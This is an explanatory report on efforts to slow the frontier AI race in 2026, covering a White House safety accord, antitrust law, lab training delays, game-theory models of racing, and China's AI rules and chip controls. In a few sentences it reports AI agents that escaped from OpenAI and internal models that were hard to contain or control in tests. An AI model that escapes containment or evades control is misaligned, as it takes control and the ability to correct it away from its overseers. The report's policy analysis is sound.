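4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" at some point.

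The first layer is useful because it covers training, which many laws leave out. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

The signatories interpreted the accord very differently. Amodei called it only "a start" and said at the White House that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but didn't name any members.

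### What rivals may lawfully agree

The accord did not address the pace of development, partly because the administration opposed a slowdown. Even companies willing to slow down together would have faced a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements among competitors to limit output, because customers then usually get less choice and pay more. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to stop improving their models for six months, that could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

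Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would have to make a similar argument to defend an agreement to slow down.

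The law's suspicion of agreements to slow a technology is also justified, because firms may make them for their own benefit and the public can't easily tell when they do. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case.

Rivals still have a good deal of freedom, depending on what they do together.

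| What the companies might do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Slow down separately, each by its own decision | Lawful, even if several do so at once |
| Ask Congress together to limit the pace | Lawful, because the Constitution protects petitions to government |
| Obey a federal law that limits the pace | Lawful |
| Share security flaws and ways of testing models | Usually lawful, if they don't exchange prices or product plans |
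| Adopt common safety tests | Often lawful, but a court may weigh the benefits against the harm to competition |
| Agree to delay models or cap their abilities | Very risky without a law that permits it |

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman welcomed federal standards but thought OpenAI could begin its safety work without new legislation or a waiver. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI can test its own models and hire evaluators without permission but would need legal protection to agree with Google on a maximum level of capability.

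On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone look like weak evidence, because executives may openly argue for regulation and the plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to restrain competition. But a lawsuit filed so quickly gives company lawyers a strong reason to advise against any private discussion of the pace of development.

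In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would suit common tests and sharing information about security flaws. It would be less useful for an agreement on the pace of development, because a letter from the Justice Department describes only the department's own intentions and can't stop customers from suing. To remove that risk, Congress would have to pass an exemption or impose the limit itself.

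### Do the calls serve the leading companies?

Dave Karpf had suspected self-interest before Sacks did, objecting that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. A rule that slowed every company equally would keep the current leaders ahead, and established firms can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than newcomers can. Large companies also have better access to officials. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were at the meeting in August where the White House presented its testing framework, while smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept the rules private.

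Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years even though people accused it of this. In his second essay, he adds that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Parekh explains that Amodei also wants the new rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would exempt most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

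The companies' lobbying suggests that their self-interest lies more in keeping safety measures voluntary than in using regulation as a barrier against small rivals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of asking for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted a barrier against small rivals would more likely support such audits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave a total of $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, who opposes binding rules.

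OpenAI answers that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as its planned policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the lack of such a policy "the big issue".

Berkowitz suggests a simpler motive: by putting safety first in public, the industry might avoid a crackdown designed by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. This motive is plausible, but it can't explain everyone's actions, since Coxon gave up his job and Hubinger's estimate was not good publicity for Anthropic. The companies' willingness to make sacrifices is better evidence of their sincerity than their written statements. They may also benefit from a slowdown and still be right that one is necessary.

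### Releases and training since the promises

The companies gave up little at first. On September 29, the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, less than two months after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Neither release broke an explicit promise, since Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

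Anthropic did more on November 30, when Amodei published his second essay. The company would delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. According to Parekh, it was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, beyond the dozens it had already moved. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic could lose some of its lead, but Eli Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay may be more valuable for the security work it allows than for the time it gives the rest of the world.

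Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and says the company may lengthen its own wait over time. He describes these voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could also abandon them.

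The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants a complete stop, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens the promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Häggström is right that the present wait is very short, but it does create a procedure that Anthropic could extend and outside evaluators could check.

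### Evaluators and the stock market

Anthropic has largely kept its promise to give evaluators access. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and the following month METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, so its publication is a good sign of METR's independence. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research review the July attack, but that single investigation had agreed limits and fell short of the continuing access Altman promised in September.

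The two companies made different decisions about going public. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This removed one source of pressure, though OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic went ahead with its initial public offering and joined the Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its leaked prospectus had warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Public shareholders will now expect growth, which could make a long delay harder to defend, but the shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the first delay. Investors may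 have thought it too small to matter, or welcomed the lower risk of a disaster.

### What employees feared in November

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and some had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders, so we can't tell from it how common these views were, but it fits what Pachocki and Hubinger had written under their own names.

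OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but warned that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until the company has better classifiers for blocking misuse. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which matters more for loss of control than the pause in general releases.

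## Why rivals who fear the outcome keep racing

The companies whose heads called for a slowdown in September 2026 kept working on stronger models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), each company can slow only its own work, so all of them go faster than any of them thinks wise. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can explain this without assuming that anyone is lying. It can also help identify what would have to change for the rivals to slow down.

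### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each must go either fast or slow. If they choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. The risk of a catastrophe is 2% if both go slow, 10% if one races and 12% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize and also costs each lab an amount L, which stands for how much the lab fears it. Each lab's payoff is then:

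(chance of winning × 100 × chance of no catastrophe) − (risk of catastrophe × L)

For example, if lab A races alone and L is 1,000, A's payoff is 0.9 × 100 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 81 − 100 = −19. The table gives A's payoff in every case. Lab B's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

| Lab A | Lab B | Risk | L = 0 | L = 1,000 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 2% | 49 | 29 | 9 |
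| Fast | Slow | 10% | 81 | −19 | −119 |
| Slow | Fast | 10% | 9 | −91 | −191 |
| Fast | Fast | 12% | 44 | −76 | −196 |

When L is 0, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B goes slow, A gets 81 by racing and 49 by going slow. If B races, A gets 44 by racing and 9 by going slow. The same is true for B, so both race and get 44, although each would get 49 if both went slow.

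When L is 1,000, each lab does best by matching the other. If B goes slow, A gets 29 by going slow and −19 by racing. If B races, A gets −76 by racing and −91 by going slow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must cooperate to catch a stag. Both going slow and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither lab gains by changing only its own choice. Both labs prefer going slow together, but each will go slow only if it trusts the other enough. With these numbers, A should go slow if it sees at least a 24% chance that B will too. If L were 500, A would need to be about 76% sure.

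The prisoner's dilemma ends when L reaches 400. From there up to 1,750, whether a side should slow down depends on whether it trusts its rival to do the same. Above 1,750, trust no longer matters. When L is 2,000, for example, slowing is the better choice even against a rival that races.

Two frightened labs can therefore keep racing because neither can reduce the risk much alone. Once B is racing, A lowers the risk only from 12% to 10% by slowing down, and it gives up most of its chance of winning. Unequal fear makes this worse. If B has no fear of catastrophe, it races whatever A does, and an A with an L of 1,000 then does best to race too. A would slow down only if it feared catastrophe enough to accept almost certain defeat.

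### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to superintelligence face a problem of trust, not the prisoner's dilemma usually described by people who think nobody can stop the race. Their reason is that the race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding growing catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

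*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple rule for when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Racing alone is worse than a joint pause if the chance of catastrophe is greater than W ÷ (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. This assumes that neither side gains or loses anything if no one builds superintelligence. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in a stag hunt.

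The rule has two weak points. A commenter on the post notes that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the level of risk needed to deter them from racing. The author also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so the risk is no greater with two racers than with one. Under that assumption, slowing down never makes the world safer once the other side is racing. The author accepts that if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing might be best whatever the rival did.

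The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence, because a country attacked with nuclear weapons can strike back, while a country whose rival secretly builds a superintelligence that obeys it has already lost. The post responds that the rule doesn't depend on how bad losing is. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Ash, because in a stag hunt, the worse it is to be the only one who slows down, the more confident each side needs to be that the other will slow down too.

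### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses gives up speed but removes that danger. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how certain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with a safe win.

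By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best by doing what the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. These figures assume the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty. At the higher level, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

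When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the other races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Subversion then occurs if losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The state behind races because the leader's pause is its only real chance to catch up.

Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so a government that accepted the 15% estimate should pause. But pausing would be worse in practice than in the model, where states that pause face no danger and one of them still wins the prize eventually. A real moratorium might leave both states without the prize for decades.

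The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to be cautious about the paper's reading of the political trend.

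### More teams and more information

Much of this literature builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

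Teams also have a level of enmity, e. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. Other formulas cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table applies these formulas to a case with full enmity and a μ of 2.

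| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger because each team has less reason to take precautions. A team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, and each team expects to win less often when there are five teams instead of two.

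Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because it gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking them. If every team also knows its rivals' capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

However, adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner will probably be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. Reducing enmity also helps. If five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%.

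### Why the White House accord may not slow the race

The economist Li Gan offers a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It considers three labs in the period after AI can automate the programming of AI systems but before it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

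Each lab has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the labs as a group. It suffers only part of the damage its speed may cause, since the other labs lose too. Going faster also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, although the group gains nothing when one lab takes the prize from another.

Gan measures how strong these reasons are by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. If a common rule sets the speed for everyone, the labs would accept the month if it reduced cumulative hazard, the model's running total of danger, by 0.25 points. A racing lab would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the damage that falls on others and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

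| Case | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, and speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
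| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures of 18 months and 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then adjusted the strength of the competition until that choice was their best one. The model adds the comparison with other rules. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, so the rule lowers the risk even without the very high starting figure, though the size of the reduction depends on that figure.

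Gan predicts that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because the companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Each lab would still gain as much as before by going faster. If the accord led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would then put all of the remaining 75% into capability. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed.

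A fall of 21 points would still be a great achievement, so the accord could be useful without slowing anyone down. The prediction about speed also follows almost directly from how Gan describes an audit, as something that can make labs do more safety research but can't delay a training run. In practice, a board committee that receives an alarming audit might order a delay. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works.

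The model also suggests that one company can reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs almost stopped its capability research, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. This is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. However, rivals could speed up instead if the prize were small compared with the rest of what they had at stake.

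### What the predictions depend on

The case for racing is strongest if the winner takes all. So far, the AI market hasn't worked like that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and even the Pentagon was able to replace Claude with competing models. Recursive self-improvement might change this, since a lab whose models speed up its own research could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Nobody has yet observed such a lead, but many people in the industry expect one, and labs act on that expectation.

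Large spending commitments also make it harder for companies to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs its revenue to keep growing, so slowing down costs it more than it would cost a company without them. Investors may tolerate a short delay, as Anthropic's rising share price suggested in November, but they haven't faced a long one.

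The models also assume that a catastrophe would harm every lab. This is very likely for an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July showed on a small scale that one lab's failure can damage others. But shared danger doesn't always make rivals careful, because people at a lab that stays out of the race can still die in another lab's accident. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a model with this kind of risk to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging the danger.

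The cap on a company's losses that weakens liability law also keeps the company's L fairly small, even if its chief executive is afraid of dying. This may partly explain why executives can sincerely warn of extinction while their companies behave as though L were close to zero.

Beliefs about risk are hard to measure and vary widely. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe. But a lab deciding whether to go faster needs to know how much risk that would add, not the total risk, and hardly anyone has published an estimate of the added risk.

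There is also some evidence that people in a race pay less attention to the risk than the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more money. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

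The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers hadn't planned these last comparisons, and a setback in the game ruined only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is therefore modest evidence about a race that could kill everyone, but it supports the idea that labs respond more to each other than to the level of danger.

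The models differ most on whether labs should be able to see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that seeing it increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms that care only about profit adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the leading AI model gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

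The results resemble the three cases in the invented game. At low risk the firms always race, at intermediate risk they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk only keeping pace is stable. Restraint can hold at intermediate risk because each firm threatens to race forever if the other starts racing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

That threat weakens if a firm can hide its internal models. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a racing lab. A firm that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which its rival can't close by racing afterwards. At intermediate risk, restraint therefore fails if discovery takes too long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators could help by speeding up discovery.

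The two models differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to cheating, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Real labs make decisions every week, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably the better guide. But evaluators can support restraint in this way only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. Gan points out that the White House accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

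In most of the models, more racers mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when an industry's resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and less into safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though each expects to lose, on average, if it reaches the goal. In Gan's model, if every lab adds its own danger, each may do less research as new labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. At least five American companies and several Chinese ones now develop advanced AI models, so two-player games probably make cooperation look easier than it is.

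### Is the race inevitable?

The models don't show that a race is inevitable. That would require racing to be every serious competitor's best choice whatever the others did, with nobody able to change that. In the models, racing is always the best choice only for competitors who have little fear of catastrophe or don't expect their own speed to add much to the risk. If the leaders of these companies believe what they have said in public, several of them probably meet neither condition, at least as individuals.

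Their behaviour doesn't fit a strict prisoner's dilemma either. OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed a major training run in 2026 without a promise from any competitor to do the same. These steps were small, and both companies also needed the time to repair their security. Still, the delays show that a leading lab can give up some speed without collapsing.

Governments can also change the payoffs. In the invented game, suppose neither lab fears catastrophe, but a regulator imposes a penalty of more than 35 on any lab that races. Going slow then becomes each lab's best choice whether or not its rival races, so the labs don't need to trust each other. If the regulator catches only half of the labs that race, the penalty has to be more than 70.

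Rivals who fear a catastrophe still may not cooperate. In a stag hunt, where each player does best by doing what the others do, racing is as stable as restraint, and the companies have been racing for years. Before slowing down, each would need good evidence that the others had done so, but the strongest models are hidden inside the companies, and antitrust law discourages them from discussing their pace. The competitor that worries least may also set the speed for everyone else. A penalty would work on that competitor too, but only if the company were subject to the same law as the others.

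## China's rules and the claim that China would not stop

The American companies' main foreign rivals are Chinese, and US law can't make Chinese companies slow down in China. American officials often give this as the reason not to pause. China regulates AI quite heavily, but its binding rules deal mostly with what chatbots tell the public.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register, in practice before launch. Officials put most general chatbots in this category.

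A 2024 technical document, the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025, explains the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions. In sample tests, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. None of the five groups deals specifically with biological weapons or loss of control.

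Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 include an article committing the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure while strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no test or threshold for developers. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst network-security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

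Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risks mainly in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and could escape human control.

| Measure | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Content shown to the public |
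| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Deception with generated content |
| Cybersecurity Law changes (2026) | Binding, but the AI article only states policy | Attacks on networks |
| Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as content |

### The five questions in China

The Interim Measures have no compute threshold, so a small distilled model needs registration just as a large one does if the public can use it. However, they exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal deployment.

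Registration happens before a model can harm the public, and it is much closer to a licence than anything in California's SB 53. But it does little about the most serious risks, because a model could pass every content test and still help a novice grow a dangerous virus once someone removed its safeguards. The guidance covers this danger, but companies that don't follow it face no penalty.

China's enforcement is strong. The regulator can demand details of a company's training data and algorithms, and it can have a service suspended. The government uses the same powers to suppress political speech, so democracies would not want to copy the whole system. China can also block foreign services that break its rules, but it has little control over a Chinese open-weight model once people abroad have downloaded it.

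If agents like OpenAI's escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the authorities would have to rely on general cybersecurity law, which forbids breaking into networks and requires operators to report serious incidents. Still, the Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the market for its political answers, so it could probably stop a training run too, at least at a large company, though it may not want to.

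### American claims and Chinese replies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States can't pause AI development because China wouldn't. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

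Many Chinese commentators see the American calls for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that the leading companies wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the article that quotes him, also points out that Anthropic was still signing huge computing contracts. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic's later training delay, though short, counts against that prediction.

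In the September essay where he called for pacing, Dario Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese companies that distil American models. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the plan would restrain China more than the United States.

The Chinese government has been less explicit. Asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat and did not say whether China would accept a joint limit.

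Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, was blunter at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). But he would allow restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Recursive self-improvement could easily produce such a system, so his exception may cover the models that worry Amodei most.

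Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with safety requirements as strict as those in civil aviation. Regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, so his comparison leaves room for restraint. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists, went further and signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

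### What Trump and Xi agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two countries also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

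The incident channel might have helped in July, when experts suspected a foreign government of attacking Hugging Face. Its value will depend on details that neither side had published by mid-November, including who would staff it and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent said the two sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This agreement limits how armies use AI, and both countries can keep it while training ever more capable models.

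Neither meeting set limits on training. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

China would almost certainly not pause alone. It is behind the United States, its advisers put development first, and its leaders have never offered to stop. It is much less certain whether China would pause alongside the United States, because Washington has not proposed it. Bessent may be right that China would not stop, but he is predicting its response to an offer that his own government opposes making.

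### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of how far China's AI models trail America's depend on what people measure. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that the usual estimate put China's best models "about seven months behind." The 2026 Stanford AI Index put the overall performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, Qi reports. Both figures could be correct, since a small difference in scores may take months to close.

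The gap may be narrower in hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee describes the finding and concludes that China is no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

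These comparisons use models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, so the true American lead could be larger. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have much less computing power to build them.

### Do chip controls slow China down?

The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train frontier models. In November Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

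There is decent evidence that US chip controls work. Tencent announced in November that its next model would be late, Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, and Z.ai postponed a release because of the latest restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Prices for controlled chips have risen inside China, which suggests the chips are scarce. By one estimate, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has about 10%.

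Some chips also get past the controls. A researcher cited by EconoTimes thought that roughly a third of China's domestic AI computing power came from smuggled chips, though he considered the estimate uncertain. Chinese companies can also make up for a shortage of chips by distilling American models. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips. Some of the present delay may therefore result from China's decision to become self-sufficient, and the delay could shrink as Chinese chips improve.

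Distillation weakens the claim that China would race ahead during an American pause. The House report finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models in this way. If so, Chinese developers would have less to copy once American companies stopped improving their models. They could probably still catch up, but copying alone wouldn't put them ahead. Given this dependence, the lawmakers can't easily argue that China would keep its full speed without new American models.

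### Spending a lead or protecting it

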